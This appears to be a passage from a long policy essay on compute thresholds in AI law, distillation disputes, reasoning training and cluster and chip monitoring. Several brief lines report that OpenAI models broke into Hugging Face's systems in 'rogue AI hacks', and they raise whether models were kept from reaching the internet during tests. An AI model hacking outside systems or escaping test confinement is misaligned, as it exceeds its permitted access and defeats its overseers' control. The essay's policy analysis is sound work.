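Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch models with a specific dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, it has to fall, because training a model with that ability takes less compute every year. If it is meant to pick out the leading models, on the theory that new dangers appear there first, it has to rise as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year since 2010.

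A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 and rose fourfold a year would stand at about 7 × 10^27 in December 2026. If it fell by a factor of three each year instead, it would stand at about 3 × 10^24, more than two thousand times lower. No fixed threshold can serve both purposes for long, and the laws do not always make clear which purpose theirs is meant to serve.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) mainly covers the most advanced models. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes that keep the law's definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It also contains a finding that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, but it leaves that risk to future legislation.

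Transformer's late 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposed a threshold between GPT-4's training compute and the compute expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and regulators would raise it if the tests found none. This is a reasonable way to notice a dangerous ability when it first appears, provided it appears in the largest models. The article deliberately did not address what to do once smaller models acquire the same ability.

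### Forecasters worried about catching too many models

Before 2026, people who counted models mostly expected thresholds to end up covering too many of them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to raise their thresholds or cope with a large number of qualifying models. The law firm Orrick similarly warned clients in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that better computing technology and continued investment could push more models over SB 53's threshold of 10^26 and bring more developers under the law.

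Estimates of the training compute for GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus all fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so all three would have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 but not the US executive order's threshold of 10^26. The best-known public estimates put no model released while the order was in force above 10^26. The order could still have been useful because it also required reports on planned training, and officials may have learned from them about models released after its repeal.

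The forecasters had good reason to expect this to change. If the largest training run had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4 onwards, it would have passed 10^26 FLOP in the spring of 2024 and reached almost 2 × 10^27 by the middle of 2026. Efficiency gains would still have let smaller developers match the abilities of older models while staying below the threshold, but the leading developers would have stayed far above it.

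### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, many with considerably less. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). AI companies usually keep such figures secret. McCandlish conceded that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by publishing them, but thought the public interest outweighed this.

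A 10^26 FLOP threshold covers fewer than half of the Claude models of 2026. The models it misses used less than a nineteenth of the compute that the fourfold trend implied for the largest training run by mid-2026. The forecasters had expected the threshold to cover too many models, but at Anthropic, at least, it covered too few.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so the way Anthropic counted doesn't explain this. But Anthropic said "most" and didn't disclose which models were above the line. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training compute of AI models, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He had previously estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models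 at 3 × 10^26, but now thinks that several of them were below 10^26. If a well-informed outsider can put a whole family of models on the wrong side of a legal threshold, regulators can't rely on public estimates to determine who is covered.

Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training one model with more than 10^26 operations. But according to the National Law Review, it only has to publish transparency reports for models that exceed that threshold themselves. If Nesov is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic but doesn't require these reports for most of the models the company released this year.

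Different legal definitions could also give the same model different compute totals. The EU's total includes compute spent on generating artificial training data, which SB 53's definition doesn't mention. SB 53 also counts a training operation the same way whether it uses 16-bit numbers or shorter, less precise 8-bit ones, which many chips process about twice as fast. Nesov suspects that wrongly assuming 8-bit training contributed to the earlier overestimate.

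Anthropic may also be unusual. McCandlish believes the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. If so, a 10^26 threshold may still catch a larger share of OpenAI's and Google's models than of Anthropic's.

Some evidence suggests that the gap has mattered in practice. SB 53 did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but that may be only part of the reason. The law is mainly about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and nobody has reported harm on that scale from the break-in. Lowering the threshold without changing the law's duties might therefore have made no difference. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August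 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The argument for a rough first filter

Critics had predicted much of this. In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute was a good guide to risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 that September, he questioned whether regulation should be based on the amount of computation at all, rather than on a system's actual risks.

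Heim and Koessler thought Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. They wanted to use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. Tests of each model's abilities would then determine what safeguards it needed. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues take the same position in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A cloud provider can check a model's training compute without learning how the model works, and can do so before release, when the number of users, another possible measure, is still unknown.

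Without some filter, regulators would have to require tests of every new model. Transformer's article argues that this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that nobody expects to be dangerous, and that the expense would hurt startups most. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace thresholds with testing alone, but a weaker one to Hooker's point about obsolescence, which the defenders largely conceded. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk, but gradually enough for regulators to revise the threshold and add other measures.

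Their advice to count only pre-training compute has aged badly. They reasoned that later stages usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. But they also cited estimates that those stages could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. SB 53 counts the later stages, which was the better choice once companies began spending heavily on reinforcement learning.

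If thresholds are only a filter, missed models are also a bigger problem than supporters of that argument allowed. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches those tests. The threshold should therefore be low, and the duties it triggers should be light. The EU set a low threshold but attached substantial duties to it, while California kept the duties light but set its threshold ten times higher.

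### Should the American line fall to 10^25?

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026 it began recommending 10^25 for large developers' models, and by October a draft federal bill from the company that used the lower figure was circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It therefore uses compute as a filter and likely harm to decide whether the government can block a model, much as Heim and Koessler recommended.

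McCandlish argues for lowering the threshold because a 10^26 line now misses some highly capable models. He also says that the lower line would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because its efficient training currently keeps many of its models out of scope. That is some evidence against self-interest, but it doesn't rule it out, since a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small competitor can.

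David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, is worried about those smaller competitors. He wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) notes that leading models are associated with roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. On this view, the threshold would cover developers whose models are far less capable than the leading ones.

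Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so they exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, if at all. The 10^27 figure is close to what the old fourfold trend would have predicted, and it may still be right for the very largest models.

Sacks's concern about small companies still applies. At the rental price in the SB 1047 example, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price will fall. But the burden depends on what the rules require. Suppose the lower threshold covers 30 more models a year and each needs a report that costs $200,000. Spending that $6 million is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by at least 0.6 percentage points. If each model instead needed a $5 million safety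 programme, the total would be $150 million, and the chance would have to fall by at least 15 percentage points.

A lower compute threshold combined with a revenue test seems better than the version either side likes least. Small companies whose models exceeded 10^25 FLOP would file a short report, and only large companies would face the costly duties. SB 53 already divides developers in roughly this way, at $500 million in revenue. A small company with a dangerous model would escape the costly duties, but officials would know that the model existed.

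### The five questions

Some versions of SB 1047 also covered models with abilities similar to those of a model trained above the compute threshold, as Transformer's article points out. That wording could have covered this year's efficient Claude models, and it would have done much better on coverage than the 10^26 thresholds that replaced it. Developers and officials would have argued about what "similar" meant, but the clause was available in 2024 and allowed for efficiency gains. The final bill, with its compute threshold and $100 million minimum, would have had considerable regret in comparison.

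A reporting rule does not delay or prevent anything by itself. No public evidence suggests that any model had an ability that would have justified emergency action during the executive order's fifteen months, so a lower threshold would probably have changed little. It would have been more useful in 2026. If officials had received security reports on OpenAI's models before July, they could have asked how the company kept those models from reaching the internet during tests, though it is unclear whether they would have.

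The reporting rules imposed a small burden, while the global cap could have imposed a very large one. GPT-4's estimated compute is about 21,000 times Miotti and Wasil's limit, so the treaty would have prevented almost every language model that people now use at work. Like Yudkowsky's falling ceiling, the treaty makes sense only to someone who thinks catastrophe is quite likely. SB 1047's burden is harder to estimate, partly because, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power and on auditors.

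The EU's threshold is the easiest to correct. The European Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, fifteen months after SB 53 became law. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in that time. The department stopped taking public comments for this review on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure. Newsom may not wait for the report. In November his administration recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would make the exact threshold less important.

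The executive order's flexibility was less helpful. The Commerce Department could have changed the order's threshold at any time, but a new president could also revoke the whole order with a signature, and the next president did so.

Lawmakers could have known that a fixed number would go out of date. Hooker warned them, the defenders agreed, and CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model of any given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, partly because of cheaper hardware. Hardly anyone foresaw that a leading company would advance the state of the art with runs below 10^26 as late as 2026. That makes 10^26 a forgivable choice in October 2023, but it was harder to defend in September 2025, when California wrote the same number into SB 53 and required another vote of the legislature to change it.

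## What did distillation and longer reasoning do to rules based on training runs?

Distillation and reasoning training both make the size of a model's own training run a weaker guide to its abilities. DeepSeek's R1, which overtook OpenAI's first reasoning model in January 2025, used roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP in training, less than half the EU's threshold. Smaller models then learned much of R1's skill at mathematics through distillation, with probably less than a thousandth of the compute already used to train them.

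Regulators can respond to ordinary efficiency gains by lowering a compute threshold. In an article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that new training methods are harder to deal with, because nobody knows how much each kind of compute adds to a model's ability. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, so a count of training operations mostly measured pre-training.

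### Where the missing ability comes from

In distillation, the student model's own training run can be small because the compute-heavy learning already happened in the teacher's run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Developers mostly distill their own models, as Meta did when it used its largest Llama 4 model to train the smaller ones. They can train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. An outsider usually gets only the finished text, which carries less information per answer.

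Extra reinforcement learning trains an existing model further. Laws such as California's SB 53 count this compute, but they count each operation equally, whether it is used for training on web pages or for reinforcement learning on proofs. If reinforcement learning improves the model far more per operation, the total understates what the model can do.

More inference compute can improve a model's answers without further training. A user can let the model write a longer chain of reasoning, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a programming problem, it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts, and automatic tests can pick out the correct program. The gain is much smaller without a reliable way to check answers.

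*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern that experiments had already found. Accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points until the model reaches its limit. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^16 FLOP to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning, which is one ten-billionth of the American threshold.

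### R1 and its students

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. It built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, took a fifth as much compute.

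DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions that R1 had helped produce. Its technical report gives the six models' scores on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong American high-school students.

| Model | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples | 72.6% |
| Qwen 32B, given its own reinforcement learning instead | 47.0% |
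| Qwen 1.5B, fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 9.3% |

The two rows for Qwen 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, are the most useful. The model scored 26 points higher after copying R1's solutions than after more than 10,000 steps of practice on its own. DeepSeek didn't publish how much compute the copying took. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the copying took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, compared with about 3.5 × 10^24 for Qwen's pre-training.

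The 1.5B model was trained on the same examples but scored less than half as much, because a student model needs enough size and prior knowledge to learn from them. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. So distillation mainly helps followers catch up, which weakens a threshold meant to mark a dangerous ability more than one meant to identify the leaders.

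### The copying disputes of 2026

In 2026 American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. Anthropic made the first of the year's large accusations in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). *28.8 Million Queries* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a later letter to the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. OpenAI made its own accusation at the end of that month, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

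| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | More than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | About 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 accounts, April to June |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 |
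| 30 September | OpenAI | Moonshot | "Wide-scale" distillation |

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* later put the number of training queries for Alibaba at 151 million.

These quantities would be ample for the later stages of training. The 28.8 million queries are 36 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. But they would not replace pre-training. At 1,000 tokens an answer, they come to about 29 billion tokens, one five-hundredth of V3's pre-training text.

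The sharpest dispute was over Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released in July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

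That is a good argument against K3 being simply a copy, but it doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning. Even if it used all of K3's parameters, training on a billion tokens of Fable's answers would take about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 chips running at 10^15 operations a second could do in less than five hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, which is consistent with the charge.

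Moonshot denies that K3 is a distilled copy. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin credited new architecture, including changes that made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. It also says that Dean Ball of OpenAI, while attacking the release of K3's weights, conceded that distillation couldn't explain the model's performance. Ball's concession is stronger evidence than Moonshot's denial because OpenAI competes with Moonshot.

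*美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), also points to Moonshot's detailed technical report, which outsiders can examine. Beijing rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Alibaba had not answered questions about the earlier letter when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the state-owned Global Times. Tian Feng, an expert they interviewed, called distillation a standard industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back.

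The American agencies claim much more than Anthropic's query counts can support. They call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, "not a supplement". But their list of models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the list may refer to later versions. The list can't explain how the original R1 overtook o1-preview. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation matters across China's AI sector.

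Large-scale querying probably happened, since several accusers with access to their own records describe it, but how much it improved the Chinese models is unknown. A fair test would compare a model trained with the copied answers to the same model trained without them, and only the accused companies could run it.

The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million because it omits the true cost of the data obtained through distillation. A compute threshold also leaves out what went into producing that data. This omission matters for safety because, as Anthropic points out, a distilled model is unlikely to inherit the safeguards that the original model's developer built around dangerous abilities. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, rivalled Anthropic's own Claude Mythos at hacking.

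Washington has so far tried to protect teacher models and has not changed the thresholds. In July the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that the government had listed no company over distillation by mid-October. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a bill that would have a federal standards agency write guidance on defending against distillation. Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, had not yet passed when Hansen (2026) argued for it in November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

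Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models. Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit conversation histories, which makes its models' reasoning harder to extract. Such defences may slow copying, but they don't show a regulator what a student model has already learned.

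### How much a little reasoning training bought

Leading developers gained more from reasoning training than from copying other developers. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which is OpenAI's o1 reasoning model set to run longer reasoning. Epoch believes that o1 started from GPT-4o and that its reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-high |
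|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest competition problems in the set) | 50% | 95% |

Epoch argues that spending the same compute on more pre-training would barely have changed the scores. Nobody ran that experiment, so this is a projection, but the arithmetic supports it. If a tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds 15 points to a test score, a 10% increase adds 15 × log10(1.1), or about 0.6 points, whereas the GPQA score rose by 29 points.

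OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 came from GPT-4o or said how much compute it took. The comparison also mixes two causes, because o1-high had more training and reasoned for longer. R1-Zero is a cleaner case because the same model was measured before and after reinforcement learning. Epoch reports that its AIME score rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps. DeepSeek gives a starting score of 15.6%, which still leaves a large gain. R1-Zero's answers also grew longer as it trained, so some of the gain came from longer reasoning at inference.

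When Epoch wrote its article in 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch thought it might soon make up most of total training compute. Growth that fast couldn't continue. Even at tenfold every five months, 10^23 FLOP in September 2024 would have grown to more than 10^28 by December 2026, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 for all their training, including reinforcement learning.

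The halts of 2026 suggest that the stage also matters for safety, since reinforcement learning was much of what OpenAI and Anthropic stopped.

### Would counting more compute have helped?

One proposed fix is to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the AI Act does and Executive Order 14110 did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such data with GPT-4o took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, though Epoch considers that an extreme case.

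It would do little about R1's students. Generating four billion tokens with R1 takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, because producing text is cheap. The valuable part is what the teacher learned earlier, so a regulator might count some of that as well:

total = student's training + data generation + w × teacher's training,

where w is a share between 0 and 1. With w at 0, the rule misses the teacher. With w at 1, every small model that learned from GPT-4 would inherit 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the EU's threshold, including a seven-billion-parameter homework helper. No evidence points to a sensible value in between. Nor could officials apply one when the student's developer denies using the teacher at all. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European, American and British approaches all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent way to check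 for distillation or fine-tuning.

Counting reinforcement learning compute more heavily than pre-training compute has a similar problem. The value of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model and on the quality of the grading. A separate reward model may do the grading, and existing rules don't count its compute. OpenAI researchers credited a general-purpose verifier for their 2025 Mathematical Olympiad result.

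European Commission guidelines from July 2025 also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on the legal duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold is high compared with the examples above, though applying it to R1-Zero and o1 is hypothetical because their developers were improving their own models.

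| Modification | Extra compute, as a share of the original | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | About 20% | No |
| o1's reasoning training (Epoch's estimate) | Less than 10% | No |
| Qwen 32B's fine-tuning on R1's solutions | About 0.04%, if the examples averaged 5,000 tokens | No |

SB 1047's fixed threshold for modifications, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would also have missed R1-Zero, since it was about 45 times the compute used for that model's reinforcement learning. A threshold of 1% of the original model's training compute would catch R1-Zero and probably o1 without burdening most businesses. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would allow fine-tuning on up to 150 billion, far more than a company needs to train a chatbot on its returns policy. But any compute threshold low enough to catch the distilled Qwen model would before long catch ordinary fine-tuning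 too, because the distilled model improved through the quality of its training examples.

### No duty on inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), a survey published in September, found that the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary code all use training compute as the trigger and attach no duty to inference. SB 53, which isn't in that comparison, also has a training trigger. The AI Act does require developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, so it covers some consequences of use. But running a model below the threshold with a hundred times more reasoning doesn't bring it under those duties.

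Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that can search and reason at length. These figures are illustrative, and the actual ratio varies by task.

A threshold on total inference compute would mostly measure popularity. A recipe assistant with 200 million users might use more compute in a day than a group using a stronger model to search for software flaws. Compute per task is closer to what matters, but it doesn't distinguish a hard proof from a cyberattack. Tools complicate this further, because connecting a model to a code editor or a database can extend its abilities without more training.

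The survey rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. A second person rated seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating, a small but reasonable check. But the ratings assume a cooperative provider. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state running its own models, and a user who downloads a model can run it without a provider monitoring it. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on privacy much more than recording a training run does.

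Rules on inference could give officials useful information about misuse of closed models, but they would do little about R1 or K3, whose weights anyone can download.

### What had people written before 2024?

Parts of this were well known. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, played far better when it searched ahead than when its network chose moves unaided, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues recount. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, which Villalobos and Atkinson published at Epoch in July 2023, described several techniques for substituting training compute for inference compute or the reverse, and discussed the consequences for AI governance. This specific warning was available to the people who drafted the executive order three months before it was issued.

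The evidence on distillation was more mixed. In March 2023, Stanford researchers built Alpaca for less than $600 by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on 52,000 outputs from an OpenAI model. Its answers looked similar to the original's. Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained this way picked up the style of the model they imitated but closed little of the gap in ability. An official who read both could reasonably have concluded that distillation was a limited problem. By 2025, however, stronger models were producing long worked solutions, and weaker models had become good enough to learn from them.

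The clearest warning about modified models came in December 2023, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* by Davidson, Denain and colleagues. They found that most of the post-training improvements they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They also said such improvements might be hard to govern because so many people could make them. The paper appeared too late for the executive order, but two months before SB 1047 and a year and a half before the Commission set its test at one third.

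Nobody in that group predicted that reinforcement learning would soon lift a model from 10% to 71% on a hard mathematics test. The general mechanism was public, but nobody had published how large its effect could be. The American drafters of October 2023 can therefore be excused for treating later training as minor. The Commission has a weaker excuse for its one-third test, which came six months after R1.

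## Would watching large computing clusters and limiting chip sales have worked?

The compute rules adopted so far rely on developers' own figures. But a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power, so a government can count the chips, ask who rents them, or block their sale. By monitoring clusters, officials could have learned who was able to train the largest models. The United States required reporting only for clusters with at least about ten times the capacity needed to train GPT-4 in two months, and it dropped the requirement after fifteen months. Its export controls have lasted and have probably kept Chinese developers short of chips, but by late 2026 the best openly available Chinese model was only about half a year behind the leaders in one important area.

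### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed giving those companies duties that banks already have. The scheme has five steps:

1. The cloud company adds up the chip-hours each customer buys, as it already does for billing, and converts them into FLOP.
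2. Before a customer reaches a set threshold, the company records its directors, its owners and the broad purpose of the project.
3. The company checks those details against government registers and sanctions lists.
4. It reports high-risk customers to the US Commerce Department. Warning signs include unexplained funding and requests for far more compute than leading models need.
5. It keeps records, and cuts off the service if the government requires it.

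Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used for models such as GPT-4. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. At 40% of that speed, a more realistic rate for training, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 15 million chip-hours.

A customer could get around the scheme by dividing that run among five cloud companies and buying only 3 million chip-hours from each. Similarly, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers avoid this by breaking large deposits into small ones. Cloud companies could share information to detect split orders, but Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. A reporting duty also needs enforcement. Few banks complied with theirs from 1972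 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting.

Cloud companies usually can't see what their customers are computing, and some sell that privacy as a feature. But they know how much power the chips draw and how the chips exchange data. Ansari reports that software using these signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Google and others also train AI on their own chips, so Egan and Heim suggested the scheme might need to cover in-house computing too.

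### What 10^20 operations a second means in chips

Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for computing clusters by capacity instead of use. Anyone who owned or was building a large enough cluster had to tell the federal government where it was and how much computing power it had. The rule, as quoted by DatacenterDynamics, covered machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

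The Commerce Department proposed two follow-up rules in 2024. The first, in January, would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those who trained large models. The second, in September, would have required quarterly reports on large training runs and clusters. The department had finalized neither rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari treats the order as evidence that cloud companies can do this kind of reporting, but it is weak evidence because the duty to check customers never took effect.

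With H100s, the line works out at 10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 chips. The time a cluster needs for a training run is

days = C / (N × r × u × 86,400),

where C is the run's compute, N the number of chips, r each chip's top speed, u the fraction of that speed achieved, and 86,400 the number of seconds in a day. At 40% use, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster a fifth of that size takes 145 days, and its owner would not have had to report it. The developer would still have had to report the model under the order's separate rule on training runs. But a list of clusters is most useful for finding developers who don't report their models, and that kind of developer could simply have used a smaller cluster and waited.

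Campaigners for a treaty want a far lower threshold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposed agreement under which owners would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s with a coalition led by the United States and China. The table compares these cluster sizes. It also includes 2,048 chips because DeepSeek used that many to train V3, the model on which R1 was built.

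| H100 chips, at 40% use | Time to match GPT-4's compute | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Above the order's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 days | 29 days | At the line |
| 20,000 | 30 days | 145 days | No |
| 10,000 | 61 days | 289 days | No |
| 2,048 | 10 months | 3.9 years | No |
| 16 | 104 years | 495 years | No |

The leading companies' clusters soon exceeded the order's reporting threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI brought about 100,000 H100s online in Memphis in September 2024 and publicly announced it. A register would have helped more with a little-known developer that had 5,000 or 20,000 chips. A threshold of 10^19 operations per second would have caught some of those developers, and the government could equally have chosen it in October 2023. The regret is still small, because no dangerous model is known to have come from such a cluster while the order was in force.

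DatacenterDynamics points out that the order also didn't specify the precision of the numbers in the calculation, so the result depends on the number format as well as the chip.

| Nvidia chip | Chips at the line, counting 16-bit operations | Chips at the line, counting 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| B200 | About 44,000 | About 22,000 |
| Rubin | About 25,000 | About 5,700 |

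Newer chips widen this gap. An owner of just under 25,000 Rubin chips could count their speed in 16-bit operations, report nothing, and then train in 8-bit. At 40% use, that cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under a week. A rule that counted each chip's speed in its fastest training format would close the gap, but it would also cover some clusters whose owners never use that format.

### Inspecting the chips themselves

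Reports and customer records still depend on people telling the truth. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system for cases where nobody can assume honesty, such as a treaty between the United States and China. The paper appeared in March 2023, the same month as the pause letter. The system combines three kinds of record.

The first is a directory in which governments would track each AI chip from the factory to its owner and record every resale. The second is a log kept on the chip by built-in software, which would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments and save a hash of it, a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original. The third is a transcript of each training run, in which the developer keeps the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

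Inspectors would then pick chips at random, look for tampering, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript that explains each one. They would check a transcript by rerunning short stretches of the training on a neutral cluster, so the developer would not have to hand over its data. A valid transcript shows how much compute and what data the run used. Inspectors could also test the finished model for forbidden abilities.

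Random checks work because a large run involves many chips and the inspectors need to find only one of them. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of an illegal run, then the number of chips to inspect for a probability p of catching it is

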